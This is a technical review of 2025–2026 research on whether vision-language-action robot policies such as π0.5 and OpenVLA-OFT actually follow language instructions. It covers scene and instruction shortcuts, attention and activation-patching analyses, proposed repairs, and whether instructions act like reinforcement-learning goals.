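*Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ICBench, which gives a robot instructions it cannot carry out. Some give the wrong colour for the object, such as asking for a white bowl when the only bowls are black. Others give the wrong colour for the destination, do both, or ask for an impossible position, such as putting a wine bottle under a cabinet with no room beneath it. The researchers measured how often the robot completed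 the original task anyway.

OpenVLA-OFT did so in 90–100% of trials for every kind of contradiction, and π0.5 in 88–98%. π0's lowest score was 76.4%, for impossible positions on Goal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models often ignore contradictory language and act on what they see.

But the colour tests are weak evidence of this. If someone asks for the white bowl and there are only black ones, picking up a black bowl is a reasonable guess at what the person meant, and a robot that treated the sentence as a prompt to interpret could make that guess. It is harder to explain putting a bottle on top of a cabinet this way when the request was to put it underneath.

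The scores on Goal also show that the models used at least part of the sentence. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on Goal 10% of the time with a blank instruction and about 98% of the time with a false colour. It evidently used the rest of the sentence to identify which of the ten tasks to do, and the false word made no difference. Similarly, a blank instruction cut π0's success on Object to 26.8%, but a contradictory one left it above 90%. For these models, an instruction seems to work if enough of its words match one used in training.

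Zhang and colleagues propose a repair that shifts some of the network's attention towards the words of the instruction, without further training. On Goal, it lowered the completion rate for impossible positions from 90.2% to 58.4% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 76.4% to 36.4% for π0, but the rate rose slightly for π0.5, from 93.6% to 96.2%. Success with ordinary instructions hardly changed. Because the test instructions were impossible, these results cannot show whether the repair helps robots do a different task correctly. In trials on a real arm, the researchers report that π0 hovered or closed its gripper on air after the repair, but they give no success rates.

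### When a word triggers a movement

A policy can also respond strongly to an instruction but misunderstand it. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In a simulated coffee-making task, the robot has to take either a red object or a blue one, with one at the top of the scene and the other at the bottom.

In training, the instructions used colour words when the red object was at the bottom and position words when it was at the top. The test swapped these pairings. The robot had already practised every movement, so unfamiliar movements could not explain a failure to reach for the right object. The table shows how often each policy grasped the right object. GR00T-N1.6 and Being-H0.5 are two other recent VLAs.

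| Policy | "top" | "bottom" | "red", now at the top | "blue", now at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

GR00T-N1.6 scored 5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was responding to the colour words. In training, "red" had always meant moving down, and the model still moved down when the red object was at the top. This is an instruction shortcut, in which the robot goes to where the named object was in training. Being-H0.5 tended to take whatever was at the top. π0.5 was closer to chance and often stopped early.

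These differences don't show up in average success. GR00T-N1.6 averages 52.5% over the four conditions and π0.5 averages 55%, although one followed a consistent wrong rule and the other had no clear rule. All the scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials per condition, so only the large differences are reliable.

A policy can respond to both the words and the image without combining them to choose the right action. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) calls this more general problem "instruction-action binding" and attributes it to training data in which the same instruction never requires different actions in different scenes.

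That cause differs from the one behind scene shortcuts, where a scene always comes with the same instruction and the policy can ignore the words. Here, an instruction always comes with the same movement, so the policy doesn't have to find the object. Giving more instructions in each scene would address only the scene shortcuts. Getting the policy to look for the object also requires varying where the objects are placed.

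### Contrasting actions with and without the instruction

Fang and colleagues propose a repair called Counterfactual Action Guidance, which applies the idea of classifier-free guidance to finished actions. For each observation, one policy produces an action with the instruction and another produces an action without it. The robot then performs

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

A value of ω above 1 exaggerates the instruction's effect. Suppose the policy would move the gripper 4 centimetres left without an instruction and 1 centimetre left with "pick up the cup on the right". The instruction shifts the movement 3 centimetres to the right, but the gripper still moves left. With ω = 1.5, the shift grows to 4.5 centimetres, so the gripper moves half a centimetre to the right (−4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5).

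The simplest version of guidance runs the same VLA twice, once with the instruction and once with a blank one. On LIBERO-CF, this raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%. Replacing the blank-instruction run with a separate network trained without instructions raised it to 21.7%, and the share of trials in which the robot touched the right object rose from 30.8% to 46.3%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. Guidance can amplify a weak response to the instruction but cannot create one. Setting the guidance weight ω too high also makes the robot's movements inaccurate.

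Fang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning π0.5 with the instruction randomly left out of some examples, a common way to prepare a model for guidance. This made the model perform much worse, with success in one group of tasks falling from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with guidance. The examples without instructions may have taught the policy to rely even more on the scene.

### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

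Lian and colleagues instead changed the training objective. They start from the identity

log [π(a | o, ℓ) / p(a | o)] = log p(ℓ | a, o) − log p(ℓ | o).

The left side is large when the instruction makes an action much more likely than the image alone does. The right side is large when seeing the action as well as the image makes the instruction much easier to guess. Someone who sees the robot put the bowl on the stove can tell which instruction it received, but seeing the arm move towards the bowl isn't enough, because both tasks begin that way. Rewarding a high ratio should therefore discourage the policy from ignoring the instruction.

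The method's loss only loosely approximates this ratio. The loss is lower when the instruction is easier to predict from an internal summary of the planned action. But that summary comes from a part of the computation that receives only the image, so it cannot contain information about the instruction that the image lacks. The method's results support it more than the derivation does.

Success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on four simulated WidowX tasks, from 47.8% to 52.6% on the 24 household tasks, and from 97.4% to 99.4% on Goal. A version with the new network components but without the new training objective reached 57.5% on the WidowX tasks, so most of the gain there came from the objective. None of these figures measures how the robot would respond to an unusual request in a familiar scene.

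### More varied instructions in each scene

The most direct solution is to record several tasks in each scene, which Lian and colleagues also recommend. Hou and Zhao tried this by generating about 150 scripted demonstrations for each of 16 new tasks and fine-tuning π0.5 on various combinations.

| Fine-tuning data | Tested on | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new task | The same task | 3.75% | 90% |
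| 5 new tasks and 1 original | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 28% |
| 5 new tasks and 40 originals | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new tasks | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new tasks and 40 originals | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The model could have reached the 90% in the first row by memorising the task, so that score does not show that it understood the instruction. The drop from 28% to 4% suggests that a few unusual demonstrations can lose most of their effect when mixed with a large number of ordinary ones. Hou and Zhao see the overall decline as a fundamental limitation of current VLAs.

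That conclusion is too strong. The model trained on 16 new tasks failed at most of them, so it had not learned them properly. Training used a single GPU, small batches and LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and a larger run might have produced a different result. Some of the scores also come from only five trials per task.

Fang and colleagues had more success with real demonstrations. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each scene and at most two of each alternative task. They then asked for four alternatives, such as taking the cup on the left or putting a cup in a basket, running ten trials of each.

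| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations of each alternative raised success from 3 to 22 out of 40 trials, even though the robot had also seen 20 demonstrations of the usual task. Guidance and extra data worked better together than either alone. With so few tasks, though, the robot may have learned those particular alternatives rather than how to follow instructions in general.

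### Simulated results and real robots

A developer could object that these tests are unfair to VLAs. Most of them use a model fine-tuned on a small set of simulated scenes, often with one task per scene. This training teaches the model to infer the task from the scene, which the tests then count as a failure. LIBERO is so uniform that a policy with no robot pretraining reached 97.4% on it, according to *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Before any such fine-tuning, the original OpenVLA usually chose the correct object of two on a real robot, and π0.7 could reverse its usual way of sorting when instructed to.

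The objection is correct that the percentages measure how a model behaves after narrow fine-tuning, not the failure rate of VLAs in general. But most users do fine-tune a VLA on a small set of demonstrations, and the same failures then appear on real robots.

In one of Fang and colleagues' real scenes, three identical white cups stood in a row. π0.5 learned from 20 demonstrations of taking the middle cup and one each of taking the left and right cups. It touched the correct cup in only 20% of trials when asked for the left one and 30% when asked for the right one. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, π0.5 learned from 100 real demonstrations of putting fruit in a basket. When the researchers moved the fruit to an unfamiliar place, the gripper closed where another object had been during training.

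Real scenes with varied instructions produced better results. Lian and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations for each of three block colours, with several blocks on the table at once so that the robot had to use the colour word. Their baseline model moved the requested block to a box in 21 of 30 trials, while their method and π0.5 each succeeded in 25. With a red block, a colour missing from the demonstrations, the baseline succeeded in 2 of 30 trials, their method in 9 and π0.5 in 7. In a similar test with four vegetables, their method succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the baseline in 71. These counts do not distinguish between failures where the robot chose the wrong object and those where it dropped the right one.

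Another of Fang and colleagues' real scenes shows how fine-tuning can hide an ability a model already has. They fine-tuned π0.5 to pick up a cup, then asked it for a cube or a basketball, neither of which appeared in the fine-tuning demonstrations. The model succeeded in 5 of 10 trials with the cube and 6 of 10 with the basketball. In four of the five failures with the cube, the robot reverted to the cup task.

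## How the instruction affects the action inside the network

When someone moves an object and the robot reaches for its old spot, the network may have failed to find the object, or it may have found it and still sent the arm to the old spot. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, so researchers have to examine or alter the network's internal computation to tell them apart. Several groups did so in the autumn of 2026. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, published that November, Zhang and colleagues compared six VLAs and then cut the connections through which the instruction affects π0.5's actions.

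### Where the gripper first closes

The study used five tasks from LIBERO's Object group, in which the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket. The researchers recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows whether the robot went to the right object even if it then handled it badly. They ran two tests from the LIBERO-PRO benchmark. In the moved-object test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another one but kept the instruction. In the new-request test, they kept the scene but asked for a different object.

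The moved-object test cannot separate the two shortcuts, because both lead to the object's old place. For the new-request test, the researchers therefore chose scenes where the scene shortcut leads to the usual target and the instruction shortcut leads to where the requested object stood in training. The requested object is now in a third place.

| Model (episodes per test) | Moved object: old place | Moved object: the object itself | New request: scene's usual target | New request: requested object's training place |
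|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (100) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA (100) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA (200) | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 |
| π0-FAST (200) | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 |
| π0 (200) | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 |
| π0.5 (200) | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 |

OpenVLA-OFT and two compact models, TurboVLA and SmolVLA, mostly repeated the scene's usual task. π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, responded to the new request but went to where the requested object had been in training. Only π0.5 reached a moved object, in 42 of 200 episodes. In the new-request test, it reached the requested object twice.

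Each test covers only five pairs of scene and request, repeated from different starting states. The difference between the two groups of models is far too large to be sampling error, but π0.5's exact percentages could change with other objects.

### Attention to the moved object

To see whether the models still located the object, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the tokens for its name attended to the image patches showing it. Across nine objects in new places, π0.5's attention to the named object was 6.4 times the average for the image. When the instruction named something else, attention to the same object dropped to 1.3 times the average. In the four other models they measured, attention to the named object was 0.8 to 1.5 times the average.

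PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which all three π models start, also attends to a moved object when the text names it. π0.5 kept this ability through its robot pretraining, but π0 and π0-FAST had already lost it before fine-tuning on LIBERO. π0.5's training on web data may be why it kept the ability, though the study did not test this.

Attention shows where information could flow, but a network can attend to an image patch and make little use of it. Testing whether π0.5 used the object's location therefore required an intervention.

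### Cutting the two routes

The instruction can affect π0.5's actions by two routes. In what Zhang and colleagues call the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the instruction, and action tokens then attend to those image tokens. In the direct pathway, action tokens attend to the instruction itself. The researchers masked one pathway at a time, in every layer, and left the images and the instruction unchanged.

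They also counted reaches more strictly. In two of the five tasks, the swap had put the requested object where another task's target stood in training, so the robot could have reached it by going to a familiar place. The stricter count excludes reaches in those two tasks but keeps all 200 episodes in the total.

| Route cut in π0.5 | Reached moved object (strict count) | Closed at its old place | Finished the task |
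|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Cutting the image route eliminated the reaches, so π0.5 was already using the object's location to some extent. Cutting the direct route more than doubled the reaches, so that route had been pulling the arm towards the old place. General damage to the network from masking might explain a fall in reaches, but it could hardly explain a rise from 15 finished tasks to 81. (The last column covers all five tasks, which is why 81 can exceed 64.)

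In unchanged scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route. In a separate run, it reached the object in 213 of 250 episodes without the image route. Either route is usually enough when the object is where it has always been, so success on familiar tasks does not show which route the robot relies on.

The direct route can evidently transmit something like a remembered place. In another experiment, on the orange juice task, the image tokens received the real instruction while the action tokens received an instruction for a different object. In 16 of 50 episodes, the gripper first closed where that other object had been during training. It never went there when the action tokens received the real instruction or none at all.

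Cutting the direct route in the same way did not help π0, which still closed its gripper at the old place in 198 of 200 episodes and never on the moved object. π0 and π0.5 therefore make the same mistake for different reasons. π0 has no working way to locate the moved object by name, whereas π0.5 has one, but the remembered place usually overrides it.

### Amplifying one route and subtracting the other

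Zhang and colleagues turned this diagnosis into a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance, which needs no further training. At each flow-matching step, the method computes v, the direction in which π0.5 would change the noisy actions, both normally and with each route cut. It then takes the differences:

v_g = v − v(image tokens cannot attend to object names),

v_d = v − v(action tokens cannot attend to the instruction).

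The first difference is the effect of the image route and the second is the effect of the direct route. The robot then uses

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d,

with a = 5 and b = 1. Setting b to 1 removes the direct route's effect completely, and a controls how much to exaggerate the image route's effect.

Fang and colleagues' guidance, by contrast, exaggerates the effect of the whole instruction, including the remembered place. When the alphabet soup was moved, the guidance reduced π0.5's reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50. The gripper mostly closed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place.

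Over all ten tasks in the Object group, with the requested object moved, Pathway-Separated Guidance raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the object from 22.0% to 52.6%. Task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The researchers had used some of these tasks and starting states to choose a and b, but success also rose on those they had not used, from 13.9% to 28.2%. On the original LIBERO tasks, success fell from 96.7% to 95.2%.

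The gains varied widely by object. π0.5 went from never reaching the moved milk to reaching it in 46 of 50 episodes, but it never reached the ketchup, salad dressing or barbecue sauce, with or without the correction. Its attention was weighted only slightly toward the barbecue sauce even when the instruction named it, so the correction probably had no useful signal to amplify. The robot reached the orange juice carton every time but finished the task in only 14% of episodes.

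How far the target had moved also mattered. In another set of scenes, where it had moved more than 30 centimetres, the correction raised the reaching rate from 24% to 50%. Replacing v_g with an artificial push towards the object's true position raised the rate to 81%. π0.5's own signal often pointed the right way but was too weak to bring the arm that far.

### When the network encodes the request but ignores it

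A month earlier, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, had reported a similar gap in π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, which also learn to predict future video frames. They kept LIBERO's Object scenes but asked for other visible objects. The four models went for the original target in 86.5–98.3% of trials. On a real robot, π0.5 did so in 80.8% of trials and went for the requested object in 10.8%.

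They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the requested object from the network's internal activations. The probes were almost perfectly accurate for both π0.5 and GR00T, before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had not erased the request. But this accuracy is unsurprising, because the probes used activations averaged over the instruction's own tokens, which include the object's name. The results do not show that the network had found the object in the image or that the action depended on it.

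Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the actions through attention. For π0.5, the instruction's share was about 26–28% on LIBERO and 9.7% on the real robot, which they consider relatively weak. This measure probably understates the influence of language, because information from the instruction that reaches the action through image tokens is counted as visual, and Zhang and colleagues found that this indirect route matters.

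Their attention map has a similar limitation, because the example may not be typical. It shows π0.5 attending to the tomato sauce when the instruction asks for barbecue sauce, which is one of the objects whose names π0.5 connected poorly with the image in the other study. Activations grouped mainly by requested object before fine-tuning and more by scene afterward. Jiang and colleagues say that none of this establishes the cause of the failures.

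Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5, when given a new request, mostly returns to the scene's usual target, but Zhang and colleagues found that it goes to the requested object's training place. The choice of scenes explains part of the difference. Each object in the Object group had one of two training places, so the original target sometimes stands in the requested object's training place. Jiang and colleagues would count a reach there as keeping the original target, while Zhang and colleagues excluded such cases.

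This cannot be the whole explanation. If π0.5 had usually taken the instruction shortcut, it should often have gone for a third object that stood where the requested object had been in training. Jiang and colleagues' figures show that this could have happened in almost no trials. It is therefore still uncertain how much π0.5 relied on each of the two shortcuts.

### Pasting one instruction's activations into another run

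Activation patching tests causation more directly than probing does. Researchers record part of the network's internal state during one run, paste it into another and see how the action changes. In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026) used it on three VLAs, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, to separate which object the robot chooses from where it reaches.

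In one run, an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right and the instruction asks for the apple. In a second run, the fruits have swapped places and the instruction asks for the banana, so the target is again on the left. The researchers paste the activation of the word "banana" from the second run into the first. The arm should still go left if the activation carries a location, but should go right, towards the banana in the first scene, if it carries the object's identity.

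In early layers, pasting the noun's activation redirected the arm to the right, so that activation carried the target's identity. Early image tokens carried the layout of the scene. In later layers, pasting text activations could redirect the arm even when the two runs had the same instruction and differed only in layout, so the text tokens there carried the target's location. In π0.5, image tokens also carried the location. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) likewise locates the choice of target in an early noun token, image tokens and a late token from which the model reads out its action.

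The part of the network that generates actions then receives this location in only one to three neighbouring layers. When Swann and colleagues let π0.5's action expert attend to the rest of the network in only three of 18 layers, the robot succeeded in 67 of 100 real trials, compared with 64 for the ordinary version.

These results are the best evidence that a VLA can combine a word with the current scene to work out where to reach. But the patching experiments covered only 13 pairs of objects, two positions and the first moment of each episode. The network may work differently later in an episode. Kim and Park (2026) found in *IMPACT-VLA* that in 25 of 30 LIBERO tasks, the type of input that mattered most to OpenVLA-OFT's success changed between phases.

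Changing the activation of a single word can also switch which task the model performs. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) tested the LIBERO version of π0.5 in two scenes that each contain two black bowls, which the instruction distinguishes by location. They kept the written instruction the same but replaced the activation of "stove" with that of "wooden cabinet", or the reverse. The model then completed the other task in 10 of 10 runs.

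Such edits worked up to layer 6 for location words but only up to layer 2 for object names. Pasting in the whole instruction's activations did not extend this range much, but also pasting in the image tokens' activations worked up to layer 13. By these later layers, the information had apparently spread from the words to the image tokens, as it must if the instruction affects the action through the image tokens.

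*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* describes a broader swap that replaced everything π0.5's action tokens receive from the images and the instruction with the corresponding state from the start of another task. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of the controls. But the robot never finished the other task, probably because it no longer had a live view of the scene.

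Patching can show that an activation affects the action, but these swaps all used instructions for tasks the robot could already do. Perales Valdes and Garg also selected scenes in which they knew the instruction mattered. A network that only used the word to choose between stored routines could pass the same test.

### Are fine-tuned policies "vision-only"?

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) discusses an earlier finding by Grant, Zhao and Wang that fine-tuned VLAs are "effectively vision-only". When the instruction was blank, pasting in the visual activations from a normal run was enough to restore nearly the same behaviour. Yet the patching studies show that changing one word can redirect the robot.

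Wulff and Cangelosi's own experiment used 10,000 moments from demonstrations of LIBERO's longer tasks. They altered the instructions in five ways and measured how well π0.5 and GR00T then predicted the demonstrator's next movements. Synonyms, more general words and the names of absent objects had little effect. Blank instructions and reversed directions, such as "right" for "left", had a much larger effect.

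The experiment always compared the prediction with the original demonstration, so it shows that words influence the action but not that the models interpret them correctly. Its findings about which layers matter are also less reliable for π0.5 than for GR00T. Most of that analysis used a fast approximation to patching, which agreed closely with real patching in GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all in π0.5 (0.09).

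They reconcile the two findings by arguing that language can change the network's internal computation even when vision alone is enough to finish the task. This fits Fang and colleagues' tests with blank instructions, in which π0.5 still usually succeeded where each scene had one task but rarely did in LIBERO's Goal group. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, random sentences similarly cut π0.5's success on Goal from 98.0% to 11.7%. "Vision-only" therefore fairly describes how some policies behave in familiar scenes with one usual task, but it is wrong as a general description of the network.

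### Looking up a routine or finding the object

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* contrasts two idealised policies. A grounded policy chooses its action from g(o, r(ℓ)), where r(ℓ) is the thing that instruction ℓ refers to and g finds it in the current observation o. A lookup policy chooses its action from k(ℓ), the training instruction most similar to ℓ. The lookup policy formalises the idea that an instruction is a key to a trained behaviour.

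People labelled what a fine-tuned π0.5 did in 381 runs with altered instructions or layouts. It followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of them and did roughly what the change required in 27%. When the researchers shifted the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it, so the familiar behaviours were not fixed paths through space. In nine runs, the researchers swapped two objects and then shifted them, and each time the arm followed the object now near the requested object's old place. The robot had selected the wrong target and then used the camera to reach it.

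The description of the instruction as a key that retrieves a stored routine fits π0 and π0-FAST well, provided that the routine can adjust to small movements. It overstates the instruction's role for OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA in Zhang and colleagues' scenes, where the instruction had no effect on the choice of target. π0.5 combines a direct route that behaves like a lookup with an image route that finds the named object wherever it is, at least for some objects.

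A robot could have that second ability whether it treats the instruction as a goal or as a prompt, since it has to find the spoon either way. These experiments cannot show which it does, because none tested whether the robot would achieve the requested result by some other means.

Training can make a policy rely less on lookup and more on grounding. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* added demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different movement because the scene had changed, and trained on each matching pair together. π0.5's average success rate with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, with 400 demonstrations for each version of the policy, successes at unfamiliar positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40.

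## Does the instruction work like a goal in reinforcement learning?

There is a simple case that the instruction works like a goal. "Put the carrot on the plate" names an outcome, and the policy receives new camera images as it works toward that outcome, so it can correct itself. The robot also often does something different when the user changes the request. An agent pursuing a goal would behave the same way.

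Each part of this case is partly true. But a policy could meet all three conditions without having learned from outcomes, so the evidence has to come from how trained policies behave when the usual way of doing a task stops working.

### A sentence can ask for more than an end state

Andrychowicz and colleagues treat a goal as a test that many states can pass. "Put the carrot on the plate" fits that definition, because any end state with the carrot on the plate passes the test.

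Other instructions do not describe a set of end states. A robot that follows "Open the drawer and close it again" leaves the drawer as it found it. "Grasp the carrot by its green end" specifies how to grasp the carrot, which may end up in the same place whichever end the gripper held. "Don't touch the glass" applies at every moment, and a robot that never moves obeys it. Judging whether a robot followed such instructions requires the whole run τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), so the reward needs the form r(τ, ℓ), which includes a test on the final state as a special case.

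Reinforcement learning can use rewards of this kind if the agent has access to enough of its own history. The mismatch is therefore with treating goals as states, not with reinforcement learning itself. But someone has to supply a reward that covers the manner, the order or the prohibition. Xie and colleagues define two instructions as having the same meaning if their expected rewards under a shared near-optimal policy differ by less than a small threshold. By that standard, asking for the carrot on the plate means the same with or without "by its green end", unless the reward depends on the grip.

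### What to do and how to do it

In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (October 2026), Park, Kim and colleagues distinguish what-level instructions, which specify the task, from how-level instructions, which specify how to carry it out. They tested five VLAs on simulated tasks with a WidowX arm. Two of the five, including Lian and colleagues' LangForce, had been designed to follow instructions more closely.

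The researchers collected failed runs and gave a video of each to a separate model, which wrote a correction of one or two sentences. The robot then tried again from the same starting state. In one condition it received the correction, in another the correction with its advice reversed, and in a third only the original instruction, with new random noise in the policy. The table shows how many of these retries succeeded.

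| Policies | Failed runs | Plain retry | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

If the policies had used the advice, good advice should have rescued many more runs than reversed advice. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the five policies. Poorly chosen corrections are unlikely to be the reason, since 44 of the 50 checked by hand fitted the failure. The plain retry did best, but that comparison is less fair because both kinds of correction reused the random noise that had already led to a failure.

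Step-by-step instructions from a second model during the task did not help either. Average success fell from 69.4% to 56.5% for the general VLAs and from 62.8% to 45.8% for the other two. Step-by-step commands had helped π0 in its developers' tests, but those commands were in the style of its training labels.

Park and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause. One sentence usually covers a whole recording, so it can identify the task but cannot explain why the arm turns left halfway through. They added 272,662 descriptions of the movement in separate segments of 43,771 recordings and retrained all five models. In about 84% of the runs they compared, the arm then moved further in the requested direction when given a correction than when given the opposite correction. For the same models retrained on the original sentences, the figure was about 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

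The new descriptions were mostly about direction, and the retrained policies improved little at following other details. They gripped the specified end of a carrot in 35% of their successful runs and put a spoon on the specified half of a towel in 44%. A policy that ignored these details would get each right about half the time.

In ordinary VLAs, the instruction seems to determine the task and little else. This is consistent with the instruction working like a goal, since a goal also leaves the method open, but equally consistent with it selecting a trained behaviour.

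### Feedback without correction

All these policies act in a closed loop, in which each action changes the scene and the changed scene affects the next action. But this feedback helps only if the policy has learned how to respond to what the camera shows.

Often the instruction has not worked like a goal. After a policy had learned to put salad dressing in a basket, Zhou and colleagues removed the dressing from the scene. The arm still reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on air. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes how, after a failed grasp, an arm may carry on to the destination with an empty gripper and open it there, as if to put the object down. An agent trying to get the object to the destination would go back for it.

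*VILAS* (2026) reports a related problem in trials where robots had to pick up several pieces of fruit one after another. After the first grasp, two fine-tuned models tended to return to the same place instead of looking for the next piece. The paper suggests this happened because the demonstrations did not vary the layout enough.

These failures do not show that cloned policies never recover, since a policy can also copy the recoveries that demonstrators made.

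### What copying leaves out

Behaviour cloning raises log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ) for every action in the recordings. A common family of reinforcement learning methods, called policy gradient, instead raises

Σₜ Aₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ)

for actions that the policy itself has tried. Here Aₜ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average behaviour from that point. Actions with a negative advantage become less likely.

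Behavior cloning does not give more weight to the actions that matter most. *PAPO-VLA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unstable grasp can make all the later movements useless, but cloning does not mark the grasp as more important than the movements around it.

Cloning also provides no value function, which an agent could use to combine parts of different demonstrations. Suppose one recording shows a closed drawer being opened, another shows a spoon going into a drawer that is already open, and no recording shows both. An agent that estimates values can learn that an open drawer is a good state when the request is to put the spoon away, and therefore that opening the drawer is worthwhile.

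Cloned policies sometimes recombine what they have learned, as RT-1 did with familiar verbs and objects and π0.7 did on a larger scale. But they do so because the network happens to generalise usefully, and it often does not, as when Hou and Zhao asked π0.5 to put objects in new places.

Behavior cloning doesn't reward a policy for finding a route that no demonstrator took. A direct test would block the usual route with a visible obstacle and leave the instruction unchanged. One of Park and colleagues' tasks comes close, but its barrier, which stood on one side of a carrot, was transparent and invisible in the camera image, and the instruction specified approaching from the open side. Across all the models they tested, the robot completed the task in 52 of 360 runs, and in all 52 the gripper passed over the barrier.

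The policies clearly ignored the advice about the route, but they reached the end state, and an agent pursuing only the end state could have done the same. The experiment is therefore evidence about instructions that specify how to do a task. It does not show what a policy would do if its usual route failed.

### Choosing a task and starting to move

Changing the instruction can change which task a robot completes. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Xie and Alanwar on LIBERO's Goal group, where ten tasks share one scene. When OpenVLA-OFT started from one task's initial state but received another task's instruction, it completed the instructed task in 97% of episodes.

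Jang and colleagues then ran six fine-tuned policies, including π0.5 and two versions of GR00T N1.7, from 200 starting states and changed only the instruction. When the instruction was empty, all six started to move in every episode, and five completed one of the scene's tasks in 30.5–94.0% of episodes. The two versions of GR00T also moved when the instruction described an impossible action, and they completed a task that nobody had requested in 61.0–73.0% of those episodes.

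So the instruction affects which task the robot does, but not whether the robot acts. A good explanation is that the policy was never trained on an example in which the right response is to wait. Every demonstration begins with a request and ends when the task is complete, and some developers delete the moments when the robot stands still.

But this is only weak evidence against the goal reading. A policy trained by reinforcement learning might also act arbitrarily if given a blank goal, because that would be just as unfamiliar. The policies' response to a prohibition is stronger evidence. Jang and colleagues put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the empty or meaningless instruction, and it did not stop any of the six policies, though they tried only this one plain wording.

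### Requests for things that are not there

An agent that understood its goal would have reason to stop or ask a question if it could not achieve that goal. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight VLAs on instructions that nobody could carry out. It rewrote the instructions for ordinary LIBERO tasks so that they contradicted themselves, named absent objects, assumed a false spatial relation or asked for something physically impossible. It then measured how often the robot completed the original task anyway.

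π0.5 did so in 77.2% of runs, compared with 94.5% when the instruction was valid. OpenVLA fell much further, from 78.7% to 22.5%. Averaged over the eight models, the robots completed the original task in 64.3% of runs when the instruction named something absent, and in 46.6% when it asked for something physically impossible.

When a policy succeeded with the valid instruction but failed with the rewritten one, the arm still approached the original object, covering on average 59–74% of the distance it had covered with the valid instruction, depending on the model. Hou and colleagues call this "Failed Persistence", and it means that even the lower scores do not show that the robots refused. Telling the policies to check the request first did not reliably help. For π0-FAST, it lowered completion under impossible instructions by 20.8 percentage points but lowered success on valid ones by 38.8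 points.

Some of these responses may be reasonable guesses at what a user meant, as with the white bowl in ICBench. But a person who guessed would usually say so, and most VLAs have no way to reply.

In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) used a method called Instruct-Verify-and-Act to train a VLA to accept a request or object to it in writing before moving. If someone asks it to close a safe and there is only a jar, it can answer that it sees no safe and ask whether the person means the jar. If someone asks it to open an elephant, it declines and ends the exchange.

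Hsieh and colleagues trained the model on 800 simulated episodes for each of nine tasks, many with false requests added. About 20% of the episodes contained absurd requests, and about 65% contained plausible but mistaken ones at a tenth of their steps. In tests, the model detected every plausible but mistaken request. The paper reports that it detected 97.8% of absurd requests, although the paper's scores for the nine tasks average 95.6%. The same kind of model without this training detected no false requests of either kind. The model trained on false requests succeeded on 42.7% of valid requests, compared with 38.7% for the ordinary model, a difference within the margin of error.

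*RationalVLA* (2025) similarly gives a model a special output for rejecting a defective instruction. Both methods show that a VLA can learn to object. They do not show that objecting follows from having a goal, because the models learned to object the same way they learned to move, by copying examples. In the jar-closing task, Hsieh and colleagues' model detected every false request but never closed the jar when the request was valid.

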